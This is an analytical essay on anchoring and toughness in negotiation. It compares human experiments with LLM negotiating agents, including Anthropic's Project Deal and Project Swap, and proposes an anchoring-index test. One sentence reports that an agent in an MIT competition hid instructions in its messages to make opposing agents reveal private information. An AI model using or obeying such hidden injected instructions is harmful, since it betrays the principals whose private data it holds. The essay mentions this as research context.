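If Ana asks for more than Ben's limit, he can't accept, but he needn't leave, because she may come down. He should restate his own number. Leaving makes sense once he thinks her lowest price is probably above $500, or when further haggling would cost him more than it is likely to gain him.

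Ben learns almost nothing about the camera or Ana's limit from a price she can't have meant. He can treat it as if she hadn't named a price, and either give his own figure or ask her for a serious one. If other sellers are available, he also has a good reason to leave, since someone who opens this way may take a long time to reach a sensible price.

### How much to discount

In the bicycle example, Carla raised her estimate by 20 cents for every extra dollar the seller asked. If the seller asked $5,000, her rule would put the bicycle's value at an absurd $1,380. The rule assumes that sellers' asks follow a bell curve centered $100 above the bicycle's value, so under it even a ridiculous ask counts as honest, if noisy, evidence of that value.

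Suppose instead that nine sellers in ten behave this way and the tenth names a random price between $0 and $2,000. The higher the asking price, the more Carla should suspect that the seller chose it at random.

| Ask | Carla's estimate if all sellers are ordinary | Carla's estimate if one seller in ten names a random figure |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | $520 | $520 |
| $800 | $540 | $537 |
| $900 | $560 | $538 |
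| $1,000 | $580 | $508 |
| $1,200 | $620 | $500 |

In the last column, the estimate peaks at about $542, when the ask is around $860, and then falls back to where it started. The numbers depend on how common the random sellers are, but a buyer who allows for them should eventually respond less to a higher ask. A buyer whose valuation keeps climbing is anchoring on the extreme asks, even if she responded correctly to the $700 ask.

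### Possible response curves

A response curve shows how an outcome changes as the opening offer becomes more extreme. If the curve is proportional, every extra dollar on the ask adds the same amount to the price. This happens when a buyer makes the same counteroffer whatever the ask and then agrees to the midpoint. If the curve levels off, each extra dollar adds less, and eventually nothing. If it reverses, a higher ask eventually leaves the seller worse off, because the buyer stops believing the seller or the talks collapse.

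The price in completed deals can keep rising after the seller's average gain has started to fall. If a seller gains nothing from an impasse, then

expected gain = chance of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this formula to separate a model's ability to close deals from its ability to get good terms. Suppose a moderate opening gains the seller $100 in 90 per cent of negotiations, and a harsh one gains $140 in 60 per cent. The harsh opening gains $40 more per completed sale, but its expected gain per negotiation is $84, compared with $90 for the moderate one.

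A researcher needs to test at least three opening offers to see how the final price varies with the opening, and also needs to count the negotiations that end without a deal. Two openings can show that a higher ask raises the price, but not whether the effect is linear or levels off.

### A factory at four prices

In Petrowsky and colleagues' single-issue experiment, participants acted as buyers of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Only the lowest ask was within the buyer's limit, and the highest was 44 per cent above it. Buyers estimated the chance of an impasse and then made up to four counteroffers. The seller never lowered its opening price and rejected any counteroffer below it.

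First counteroffers rose by about 0.32 standard deviations for each $5 million increase in the opening ask, and final counteroffers by about 0.50. Buyers also thought an impasse was more likely after a higher ask. The researchers assigned the opening asks at random, so the asks caused these differences. But the figures are average slopes, so they don't establish that counteroffers rose in proportion to the ask. A curve that flattened after $26 million or $31 million could produce similar slopes.

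The first counteroffer is a cleaner measure of anchoring, because at that point the buyers differed only in the opening price they had seen. By the final counteroffer, the seller had also refused to lower the price, so the larger effect there may be partly due to the refusals.

In the meta-analysis, across experiments that compared an ambitious opening offer with a moderate one, each additional 1 per cent of difference between the two was associated with an increase of 0.045 standard deviations in the effect on the agreement. At that rate, an opening 10 per cent higher would improve the agreement by about 0.45 standard deviations, but one twice as high would improve it by an implausible 4.5. The rate therefore probably holds only for the moderate differences that researchers usually test.

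The average benefit of 1.14 standard deviations is probably an overestimate, because several checks suggested that studies with significant results were more likely to be published. One correction for this reduced the effect to 0.56, which is not clearly different from zero, and another reduced it to 0.32, though a third left it unchanged. The benefit also varied widely between settings, with most true effects estimated to lie between −0.12 and 2.40.

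Ambitious openings made a deal less likely, with an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, and this estimate showed no sign of this bias. But it comes from only 13 effects in seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations, compared with 187 effects for the benefit to the agreement. Researchers have often left impasses out of their analyses, so the gains from opening high are much better documented than the losses.

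Keniston and colleagues found that midpoint offers were rare in real markets when the opening offers were far apart, which may mean that the curve flattens. However, the parties chose their own openings, and the frequency of midpoint offers doesn't show how the average price changed.

### Why talks collapse

Petrowsky and colleagues also asked the buyers how they had felt about the seller's first offer. In the single-issue experiment, anger accounted for 42 per cent of the explained variation in how likely buyers thought a deal was, but only 3 per cent of the explained variation in their first counteroffers. The seller's apparent power accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in first counteroffers and almost none in how likely buyers thought a deal was. A high ask therefore seems to raise counteroffers and endanger the deal through largely separate reactions. The buyers reported these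 reactions after the bargaining, so their answers may partly reflect how it had gone.

The evidence only partly supports selective accessibility. Buyers who thought more about the plant's benefits made higher counteroffers, as the theory predicts. But buyers who received higher asks reported thinking about its benefits less, when the theory predicts they would think about them more. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that the highest asks upset buyers too much for them to dwell on the plant's good points. If so, an anchor may stop bringing favourable facts to mind once it becomes offensive.

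### Harsh demands within the limit

Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026), in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, studied demands that were harsh but usually worth accepting. They recruited 290 people to play entrepreneurs and investors. In the version with one investor, the investor had 200 points to put into a start-up, and the pair had 90 seconds to agree on the investor's share. The start-up had a 20 per cent chance of becoming worth 2,200 points and was otherwise worth 200, so it was worth 600 on average. Without a deal, the investor kept the 200 points, and the entrepreneur got nothing in one version and 160 points in another.

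An entrepreneur who gets nothing without a deal gains from any positive share, so even a demand for 95 per cent is within the entrepreneur's limit. In the plant experiment, by contrast, three of the four openings were above the buyer's limit. On average, investors facing these entrepreneurs opened by demanding 71 per cent, and the entrepreneurs opened by offering 37 per cent. The two sides failed to agree in 17 per cent of rounds, although almost any deal would have left both better off.

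For each extra percentage point a single investor first demanded, the chance of agreement was 0.6 percentage points lower, but the investor's final share was 0.384 points higher if the investor and entrepreneur reached a deal. Entrepreneurs faced the same trade-off. For each extra point they first offered, the chance of agreement was 0.5 points higher, but they kept 0.291 points less of the company if they reached a deal.

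The table shows roughly what these slopes would mean for an investor who opened 10 points higher than usual against a penniless entrepreneur with ordinary shares. The second column is an illustration, because the slopes are averages over all the one-investor versions and Kagan and colleagues did not measure this case separately.

| | Usual opening | Opening 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 83% | 77% |
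| Investor's share in a deal | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Investor's expected gain over keeping the 200 points | 116 points | 126 points |
| Entrepreneur's expected gain | 215 points | 182 points |

The investor gains about 10 points and the entrepreneur loses about 33. The difference is value lost because more negotiations fail. On these figures, the investor still gains by demanding more, but each additional point demanded adds less.

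Kagan and colleagues describe these patterns as anchoring, but the players chose their own openings, so stubborn investors could explain both the higher shares and the extra impasses. The time limit could also explain the impasses, since a wide gap takes longer to close and the players had only a minute and a half. When an entrepreneur bargained with two investors separately, each additional point in the first demand still went with a share 0.129 points larger, but a higher demand had no significant relationship with the chance of a deal.

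The evidence on people therefore suggests that a more extreme opening gets the opener better terms when a deal is reached, but makes a deal less likely. Making the opening more extreme must eventually reduce the opener's expected gain, but neither experiment shows where that happens or where the terms stop improving.

### Aggressive sellers in Project Deal

The most realistic evidence on models comes from a market in second-hand goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which language models traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

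Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus versions, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four versions, the agents made 782 deals at a median price of $12.

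Some participants asked for friendly bargaining, while one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items. But these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to this difference. To compare the bargaining itself, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between each seller's minimum price and asking price the agent had captured. The remaining advantage was about $0.95 and not statistically significant.

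The experiment is only weak evidence that a high asking price works and an aggressive manner doesn't. Nobody assigned the asking prices at random, and the aggressive sellers may have owned better things. Someone selling a snowboard will both ask for more and receive more than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic gave the same seller different models in different versions of the market, so it could compare the two models on the same item. But each seller's instructions stayed the same in every version, so it couldn't compare aggressive and friendly instructions that way.

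One item, a lab-grown ruby, does allow a closer comparison. An Opus agent listed it at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. In another version of the market, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and settled for $35. The higher asking price may have helped, but the model and the competition among buyers also differed.

The study also had too few participants to show that aggression has no effect. The reported p-value for the $0.95 advantage implies a confidence interval from a loss of about $0.80 to a gain of about $2.70, and $2.70 would matter for a $12 item. The result for aggressive buyers is even less certain. They paid $0.56 more on average, but the interval includes a saving of over $3. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as having Opus as their buyer did ($2.45, which Anthropic counts as a meaningful advantage) without the study detecting it.

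Aggressive sellers' items were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not significant either, and a moderate fall in sales remains possible. The setting was also unusually gentle. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, one of them wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", and Anthropic didn't set out to make the market adversarial. Anthropic also notes that its finding on instructions is in tension with earlier work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects the results.

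### Which curve fits models?

None of the model experiments discussed so far tested enough different opening offers to show how their effect changes as they become more extreme. Oh and colleagues compared two asks that differed by only about 6 per cent, and neither Takenami and colleagues nor Anthropic set the opening figures. None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026.

They support only the claim that higher asks tend to go with higher prices, at least over modest distances. They don't show whether a model asked to pay ten times the market value would counter higher than one asked to pay twice as much, counter with the same amount, or walk away. The answer may also depend on the prompt. A model that splits the difference and has no stated limit could agree to a much higher price as the ask rises. If it has a firm limit of $550 and obeys it, either the price levels off at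 $550 or the talks end.

Walking away is a separate skill. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models against scripted opponents and included negotiations in which no price suited both sides. They counted any deal in these negotiations as a failure, because either the model or its opponent had to take a loss. When some price did suit both sides, the leading models nearly always reached a deal but differed in how much of the gain they captured.

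### Insults, pleas and refusals

An extreme number often comes with other kinds of pressure, such as insulting the buyer's offer, begging for more money or repeating the same price. But a seller can use either without the other. Ana can ask for $5,000 politely, or call Ben a cheapskate while asking for $420.

One negotiation in Project Deal shows how hard it can be to tell why a seller lowered its price. A participant had told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. When another agent offered a broken folding bicycle for $75, the cowboy agent called itself "just a humble cowpoke tryin' to make it in this world", pointed out problems with the tyres and the latch, and offered $55. The seller proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. The seller may have responded to the plea, to the faults in the bicycle or only to the $55 offer. Meeting halfway fits a habit of compromising,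 but the seller might have held out for more against a less pitiful buyer.

A researcher could separate the effect of the number from that of the plea by keeping the $55 and removing the plea, or by keeping the plea and changing the number. Kagan and colleagues avoided the problem by letting players exchange only offers, so no insult or plea could have caused the impasses. Zhang and colleagues' "adversarial" opponent combines hard bargaining with pressuring language, so a model that does badly against it might be yielding to the prices, the words or the slow concessions.

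These two failures need different remedies. A buyer that gives too much weight to a $5,000 ask needs to discount the number, while one that gives in to begging may have valued the camera correctly throughout. Training a buyer against hostile sellers could teach it to ignore abuse but still leave it vulnerable to a polite seller who asks an absurd price.

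## Why resistance to anchors differs from toughness

*Toughness* is how much an agent demands and how little it concedes, averaged over situations. *Resistance* to anchors is how little its offers change when an uninformative number changes. A tough buyer can still be influenced by the seller's opening price, and a generous buyer can ignore it. A single negotiation isn't enough to tell the two traits apart, because a low counteroffer looks the same whether the buyer always bids low or does so only when the seller opens low.

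### Four buyers

Suppose a buyer's first counteroffer *c* depends on the seller's opening price *p* in a straight line:

*c* = *a* + *b* × *p*

The slope *b* is how many dollars the buyer adds to its counteroffer for each extra dollar the seller asks. Buyer A always counters $400, so its slope is zero. Buyer B counters $100 plus half the ask. If the seller asks $600, both counter $400, and we can tell their rules apart only by trying a different ask. The table adds buyer C, which always counters $480, and buyer D, which always counters half the ask.

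| Buyer | Rule | Ask of $500 | Ask of $600 | Ask of $800 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tough, unmoved | 400 | $400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| B: mild, steerable | 100 + 0.5*p* | $350 | $400 | $500 | $417 |
| C: mild, unmoved | 480 | $480 | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| D: tough, steerable | 0.5*p* | $250 | $300 | $400 | $317 |

"Tough" and "mild" are relative here. A is tougher than C, who also ignores the ask, and D is tougher than B, who follows it just as closely.

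The constant *a* doesn't measure toughness by itself, because it is the buyer's answer to an ask of zero, which no seller makes. A's constant is $400 and B's is $100, yet they are equally tough when the seller asks $600. It is more useful to write the line around a typical ask:

*c* = *m* + *b* × (*p* − 600)

Here *m* is a buyer's counteroffer to an ordinary ask of $600, so a tougher buyer has a lower *m*. It is $400 for A and B, $480 for C and $300 for D, which makes D the toughest and C the mildest. This ranking holds only near the typical ask. If the seller asks $1,000, D offers $500 and C offers $480.

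The line covers only first counteroffers to moderate asks. A researcher can draw the same kind of line for later offers, the highest price the buyer accepts, or the final price. One agent may have a different slope in each. In the apartment sale, for example, the GPT-4o buyer's counteroffers stayed the same while the price it accepted rose.

### How much the ask should count

The best slope isn't always zero. It depends on what the ask reveals. Take Carla again, with her contract to resell the bicycle for $550. She makes one final offer to a seller whose lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere in a $200 range. If that range starts at *L*, her best offer is (550 + *L*)/2, which gives the $425 and $475 of the earlier example. If each extra dollar on the ask should raise *L* by *w* dollars, her offer should rise by half as much:

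best *b* = *w*/2

If the seller chose his ask at random, *w* is zero and so is the best slope. If sellers who ask $100 more tend to have a lowest price $40 higher, *w* is 0.4 and the slope should be 0.2. Suppose instead that every seller adds a markup to his lowest price, with all markups between $150 and $350 equally likely, and Carla knows nothing else about him. Then *L* is the ask minus $350, *w* is 1, and her best offer is 100 + 0.5*p*, which is exactly B's rule. B's rule is therefore the best available policy in a market where asks follow the sellers' real limits in this way, but an error in one where asks are arbitrary.

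In the second market, A's flat offer of $400 is the mistake. After an ask of $500, the seller would accept $350 or less, so A overpays by at least $50. After an ask of $800, no seller would accept less than $450, so A never gets the bicycle. A would offer $400 even to a seller who asked for $350. A buyer whose slope is too low ignores evidence, which is different from resisting anchors. A resistant buyer has a slope near zero when the ask carries no information and near the right value when it does. The table therefore labels A and C "unmoved" rather than "resistant", since their rules don't distinguish between the two situations.

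### The argument for resistance

Firmness means holding to the principal's interests and limits under pressure. How tough a firm agent should be depends partly on what the principal wants. Someone who needs a bicycle by Friday may reasonably prefer C to A. It is harder to think of a principal who would want an agent to follow an empty number, and the reasons can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent should accept worse terms only when that serves its principal, for example because the item is worth more than it had thought or because the deal would otherwise fail.
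2. An uninformative number gives it no such reason.
3. The other side can choose that number freely.
4. So an agent that follows the number gives away its principal's money for nothing, and the other side decides how much.

Resistance to anchors differs from toughness even when the principal is generous. Some participants in Anthropic's office market wanted to seem nice, and an agent that pays slightly above the going price can serve that wish. But a generous principal would want the agent to be equally generous to every seller, whereas an agent that follows the asking price is most generous to whoever asks for the most.

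The claim about uninformative numbers is nearly true by definition, and it covers fewer real openings than it may seem to. A number is uninformative only if the buyer can learn nothing from it about the item, the seller's limit or what the seller will do next. If a seller will leave unless he is offered at least half his ask, the ask gives the buyer a reason to offer more. Clear examples of uninformative numbers are those from a random device and asks from sellers known to pad their prices in no consistent way.

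Sellers can choose high numbers more freely than low ones. A seller who asks $800 instead of $600 risks only an impasse, but one who asks $350 may have to sell at that price, because the buyer can say yes. A sensible buyer should therefore respond more to a surprisingly low ask than to a surprisingly high one, and a straight line can't describe that difference.

If the argument holds, toughness offers little protection. A seller can get B to offer Carla's full $550 by asking $900, and can get the same offer from D by asking $1,100. D is tougher, offering $100 less than B at every ask, but the seller can offset that by asking $200 more. No ask will get more than $400 from A or $480 from C.

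A steerable buyer also loses money when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the sellers' lowest prices are spread evenly from $300 to $500, and their asks are $500, $600 or $800 with equal probability, independent of those lowest prices. Each buyer has Carla's limit of $550, and its counteroffer is final.

| Buyer | Chance of a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A: always $400 | 50% | $75 |
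| B: $100 plus half the ask | 58% | $58 |
| C: always $480 | 90% | $63 |
| D: half the ask | 17% | $25 |

A buyer who always offered B's average of $417 would get as many deals as B and gain $78. B gains $19 less because it offers too little after low asks and loses deals, then offers too much after high asks and gets every deal at a poor price.

Buyers in de Haan and Linde's study gained little from their chance to anchor sellers, so it would be too strong to say that people can be exploited at will. Language models may be easier to exploit. If many buyers use the same model, a seller can open an account, test a hundred asking prices on the model in private, and then use the most effective one on all those buyers.

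Some builders of negotiating agents already look for any tactic that influences a model. The French technology site Clubic describes an analysis of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT, by Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that got its opponents to reveal private information. An inflated asking price is a much milder tactic, and a marketplace could not easily enforce a rule against it.

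### Does an unmoved agent pay for its stubbornness?

One objection is that reciprocity keeps negotiations going. People expect some concession in return for their own, and an agent that ignores the other side's figures may seem not to be listening. The success of exact midpoint offers among people suggests that reciprocity helps, and a friendly manner may help too. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues in which language-model agents that seemed "warm" reached agreements more often.

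Warmth is easy to reconcile with resistance, because an agent can be polite about a number without following it. Reciprocal concessions are harder to reconcile. Suppose a buyer counters at $400 whatever the seller first asks, then goes up 50 cents for every dollar the seller comes down. If the seller goes from $600 to $500, the buyer rises to $450. If the seller goes from $800 to $500, the buyer rises to $550. The slope of the buyer's offer against the seller's opening ask is zero in the first counteroffer and one half in the last, so the seller can get a higher offer by inflating the opening ask and then conceding.

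Carla, the buyer, can fix this by rewarding only the part of a concession that lies below an ordinary ask. If she sets the threshold at $600, the seller's drop from $800 to $600 earns nothing and the drop from $600 to $500 earns $50, so she ends at $450 whether the seller opened at $800 or $600. But a seller who sincerely believed in his $800 will see his first $200 go unrewarded and may leave, so the objection still partly holds. Whether a concession is worth making depends on how much it raises the chance of a deal. Moving from $400 to $450 cuts Carla's gain from $150 to $100. If $400 gets her a deal 60 per cent of the time, $450 is the better offer only if it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

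A rigid agent loses deals because it bids low and refuses to move, which is toughness. In the table above, buyer C ignores the ask and makes the most deals. A principal who worries about losing the bicycle can tell the agent to offer more to everyone. The evidence on people is consistent with this, since the impasses that Petrowsky and colleagues and Kagan and colleagues recorded were associated with ambitious demands. Neither study measured whether people who ignored uninformative numbers reached fewer agreements.

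Two unmoved agents might also deadlock. If Ben's agent offers $400 for the camera every time and Ana's asks $440 every time, they will never agree, although there is $200 to share. But an agent can ignore an anchor and still make concessions. Suppose Ana's agent starts at $480 and comes down by $20 a turn, Ben's starts at $340 and goes up by $20, and Ana's agent accepts once its next ask would be no higher than Ben's latest offer. They agree at $400, and neither agent's offers depend on the other's opening.

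Under such schedules a higher start would still raise the price, as it did for the bicycle. Ben can prevent this by setting a ceiling on what his agent offers, but the agent will then fail to reach a deal with some sellers who would have sold for slightly more. Setting a ceiling is therefore again a choice about toughness. An agent could also ask its principal before letting a deal fail. Clubic, citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation norms for its agents and wants to determine when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. The same sources say it is also an open question how wary an agent should be of the AI on the other side without becoming paranoid.

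### Better terms, equal losses

A tougher model, meaning one that gets better prices in ordinary negotiations, doesn't necessarily lose less to a high opening. The o1 buyer that Takenami and colleagues tested got better ordinary terms than GPT-4o (a utility of 0.21 against −0.04) but lost about as much when the opening was high (0.40 against 0.38). In terms of the line, o1 looks like a buyer with a lower *m* and about the same *b*. With some 322 negotiations per condition, the margin of error on the difference between the two losses is about 0.06 either way. So o1 could be slightly more resistant than GPT-4o, but not by an amount comparable to its lead of 0.25 in ordinary terms.

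QwQ got better ordinary terms than Qwen2.5 and resisted anchors better, so the two properties can also improve together. But among the four models that negotiated against copies of themselves, those with better ordinary terms lost more to anchoring. Llama 3 had the best ordinary terms as a buyer, with a utility of 0.42, and lost the most, 0.63. GPT-4 Turbo had the second-best terms and the second-largest loss, and Qwen2.5 was third in both. GPT-4o had the worst terms and lost the least.

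The buyer that looked toughest in ordinary negotiations lost the most when the seller opened high, so ordinary toughness was a poor guide to resistance. This doesn't establish that tough buyers are more susceptible. Llama's large loss may reflect a Llama seller that followed its instruction especially closely. The instructed sellers also got most of the way to their target price in every model, so buyers with good ordinary terms had more to lose.

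### The Concession-Rigidity Index

*LLM Rationalis?* proposes a measure that might seem to capture resistance. Shah and colleagues used a house sale from an earlier study of people. Buyer and seller both knew the asking price of $240,000 and had the same description of the house and of recent sales nearby. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 each negotiated against itself 100 times, and the researchers compared these negotiations with the human records.

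They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. The curve is flat while a negotiator holds out, steep while it concedes, and flat again when it has finished. If *k* is the steepness of the curve and *T* is the number of rounds, then

Concession-Rigidity Index = 1 − 1.32 / (*k* × *T*)

The quantity 1.32/*k* is roughly how many rounds the steep part lasts. In a five-round negotiation with *k* = 1, the negotiator does most of its conceding within 1.32 rounds and the index is 0.74. If *k* is 0.27, the conceding takes up nearly all five rounds and the index is close to zero. (The paper's derivation defines the steep part by the points where the curve moves at half its top speed. Those are 1.76/*k* apart. The 1.32 fits the points where it bends most sharply.)

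These are the medians for the version in which the two sides could write freely.

| Negotiator | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

GPT-4.1-mini is the least rigid buyer in the table, yet it paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. It captured the entire bargaining range, which contradicts Shah and colleagues' interpretation of its flat curve and negligible rigidity as a sign of over-compliance. GPT-4o-mini is the most rigid seller, yet it sold at its own minimum. The rigidity index doesn't track toughness because it depends on when a negotiator concedes, not on how much. A buyer who goes from $225,000 to $235,000 in a single move scores close to 1, while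 one who raises its offer by $50 a round scores close to 0.

The low score may not even mean steady concessions. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer typically started and finished at $225,000, so it may have barely moved in many negotiations. If all the offers are equal, the curve is flat, any value of *k* fits equally well, and the index is meaningless. Shah and colleagues also describe the index elsewhere as the share of turns in which an agent doesn't concede, and by that definition a buyer who never moved would score 1. The curve also has four adjustable parameters, and the negotiations lasted only about five turns, so there are very few offers to fit it to.

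The index also can't show the slope *b*. The asking price was $240,000 in every negotiation, so we can't tell what the buyers would have done if the seller had asked $230,000 or $260,000. At a fixed ask, A and B would make the same first counteroffer, and they would get the same index if they then conceded on the same timetable.

Shah and colleagues also varied evidence that should affect the price, rewriting the prompts to make each side strong, weak or neutral. A strong seller had plenty of interest in the house and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell in a recession "come what may". With the house description included, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six combinations, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. For o4-mini, the price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, although a strong seller should get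 the higher price.

A model that settles at the same price whatever the circumstances might well show a slope near zero if someone varied the ask, but that alone wouldn't show that it resists anchors. The prompts partly justify the models' rigidity. They kept the same numerical limits in every scenario, although a seller with better alternatives should normally have a higher minimum. The published buyer prompts also name $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that insisted on it was following instructions. Each agent read only about its own position, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have treated evidence from the other side.

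### Ruthless agents in a book swap

If toughness and resistance are separate, telling a model to be tough may not make it any more resistant to anchors, and may not even make it much tougher. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched and haggled with the other agents to get each employee a book they would enjoy. Anthropic later reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

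Clubic reports that there were 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also look out for everyone leaving with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, so the instruction changed how the agents traded. But the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on a measure of how well each agent did for its participant. Agents running on Opus, the larger model, scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku. Aggressive instructions had also made little measurable difference in Anthropic's earlier market for second-hand goods.

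The score has a weakness as a measure of firmness because it relies on Claude's ranking of the books, and an agent that concedes little while pursuing the wrong book isn't holding to its principal's interests. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and it attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their participants rather than to how they traded.

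The agents were swapping books, so there was no asking price to inflate, and the experiment doesn't bear directly on anchoring. Nor does it show that instructions never matter. Takenami and colleagues' sellers gained a great deal from a prompt to open above their target. That prompt specified a move, whereas "be ruthless" describes only an attitude, and the agent has to work out what to do. A buyer told to be ruthless might offer $100 less at every asking price, as D does compared with B, and still add 50 cents for each extra dollar the seller asks.

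## How to measure susceptibility apart from toughness

A researcher can measure toughness and susceptibility separately by repeating the same negotiation many times and changing only the opening.

### A test in six steps

Suppose a researcher is testing a model that buys bicycles for Carla, who can resell each one for $550.

1. State the agent's reservation value in the prompt as a number, here $550, and keep it the same in every run.
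2. Replace the seller with a script, so that only its opening price differs between runs.
3. Draw each opening at random from a fixed list, such as $450, $600 and $750.
4. Ask what the bicycle is worth and what the seller would accept, both before and after the agent sees the opening.
5. Record the first counteroffer, the later offers, the final terms and every impasse.
6. Run the test with the same openings under two labels, one describing them as random and the other as informed.

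When the seller's opening price varies, the script can't hold both its later prices and its concessions fixed. If the seller's second price is always $430, it comes down by $20 from an opening of $450 and by $320 from an opening of $750. A buyer that rewards concessions will treat the two cases differently. If the seller always comes down by $20 instead, its second price is $430 in one case and $730 in the other, so the higher opening also raises the seller's later prices. The buyer's first counteroffer avoids this problem because the seller hasn't conceded anything yet. For later offers, it is best to run both versions of the script.

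Drawing the seller's opening price at random from a list breaks the link between that price and the seller's costs. This link made the correlations in NegotiationArena hard to interpret. The prices on the list should also be equally round, since a round price can signal that a seller is willing to deal.

Asking an agent for a valuation during the negotiation could affect the result, because the answer stays in its context and may influence its later offers. The researcher can avoid this by using separate copies of the model. One copy values the bicycle from its description alone, another sees the description and the opening offer, and a third bargains without being asked for a valuation. Comparing the estimates with the offers helps separate anchoring from a habit such as meeting in the middle.

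A price mentioned in conversation may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by giving agents one command for making offers and another for sending messages, so the software can record every binding offer without interpreting the text.

For the random label, the prompt should say that a program drew the figure, that the seller has never seen it and that the agent can't accept it. If the agent can accept a price of $450, it learns something about the seller from that price, even if a die chose it. For the informed label, the prompt could say, truthfully, that a seller's lowest acceptable price is between $50 and $350 below the ask, with every figure in that range equally likely. For the openings listed above, a buyer with Carla's limit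 and one final offer should then offer 50 cents more for each extra dollar on the ask, so the researcher has a correct answer to compare with the agent's.

### The anchoring index

The *anchoring index* that Huang and colleagues applied to models' estimates goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's work on people in 1995. It works for bargaining too, with the first counteroffer in place of the estimate:

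index = (median counteroffer after high opening − median counteroffer after low opening) / (high opening − low opening)

Suppose informed openings of $450 and $750 get median counteroffers of $410 and $500. The index is 90/300, or 0.30, so the agent offers 30 cents more for each extra dollar the seller asks for.

Toughness doesn't affect the index. An agent that offered $100 less each time, $310 and $400, would also have an index of 0.30. To measure toughness, the researcher can compare how much the agents offer in response to the same ordinary ask, such as $600. If counteroffers rise linearly with the ask, the first agent offers $455 at that price and the tougher one offers $355. In the earlier model of four buyers, the index is the slope *b* and the offer at $600 is *m*.

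Now suppose the median counteroffers are $420 and $480 when the same numbers are labeled as random. The index is 60/300, or 0.20, so two-thirds of the original shift remains. If the agent understood the label, it had nothing to learn from the numbers, so most of the original shift wasn't learning. It could be anchoring or a habit of splitting the difference, and the researcher also needs the agent's estimates to tell them apart.

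The difference between the two indices, here 0.10, measures how much the agent's response depends on whether the number is informative. Jhang used a similar difference to compare random numbers with a reliable source. If the counteroffer is final, a perfect agent would score 0.50 with the informed label and zero with the random one. The agent in the example therefore gives too little weight to the informed number and too much to the random one. An agent that scored zero with both labels would be ignoring every opening.

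A firm limit can make a susceptible agent look resistant. Suppose an agent offers $200 plus half the opening ask, but never more than Carla's limit of $550. With openings of $750 and $1,050, it offers $550 both times and its index is zero. With openings of $450 and $600, it offers $425 and $500 and its index is 0.50. Researchers should therefore include openings low enough to keep the agent's counteroffers well below its limit.

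The precision of the index also depends on the number of runs. If counteroffers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50, then 100 runs at each opening give a margin of error of about 0.06 for a single index and about 0.08 for the difference between two. With 25 runs, the margin for the difference is about 0.16, which is too wide to distinguish 0.30 from 0.20.

### What common scores hide

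A rank correlation doesn't show the size of an opening's effect, and self-play results depend on how a model behaves as both buyer and seller. Suppose two models follow the same rule as buyers, offering $100 plus 40 per cent of the ask, and the seller always accepts. As sellers, one opens at $800 and the other at $600. In self-play, the first model pays $420 as a buyer and the second pays $340. The second pays less only because it faced a lower opening ask, not because it is a better buyer.

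A tournament between different models partly solves this problem. Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models play both roles against every model, in 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model, which had both the highest share of the gains and the highest deal rate, opened far above its cost as a seller and then conceded enough to close deals. But a model can do well because it opens well, and its average score doesn't show how it responds when its opponent opens high.

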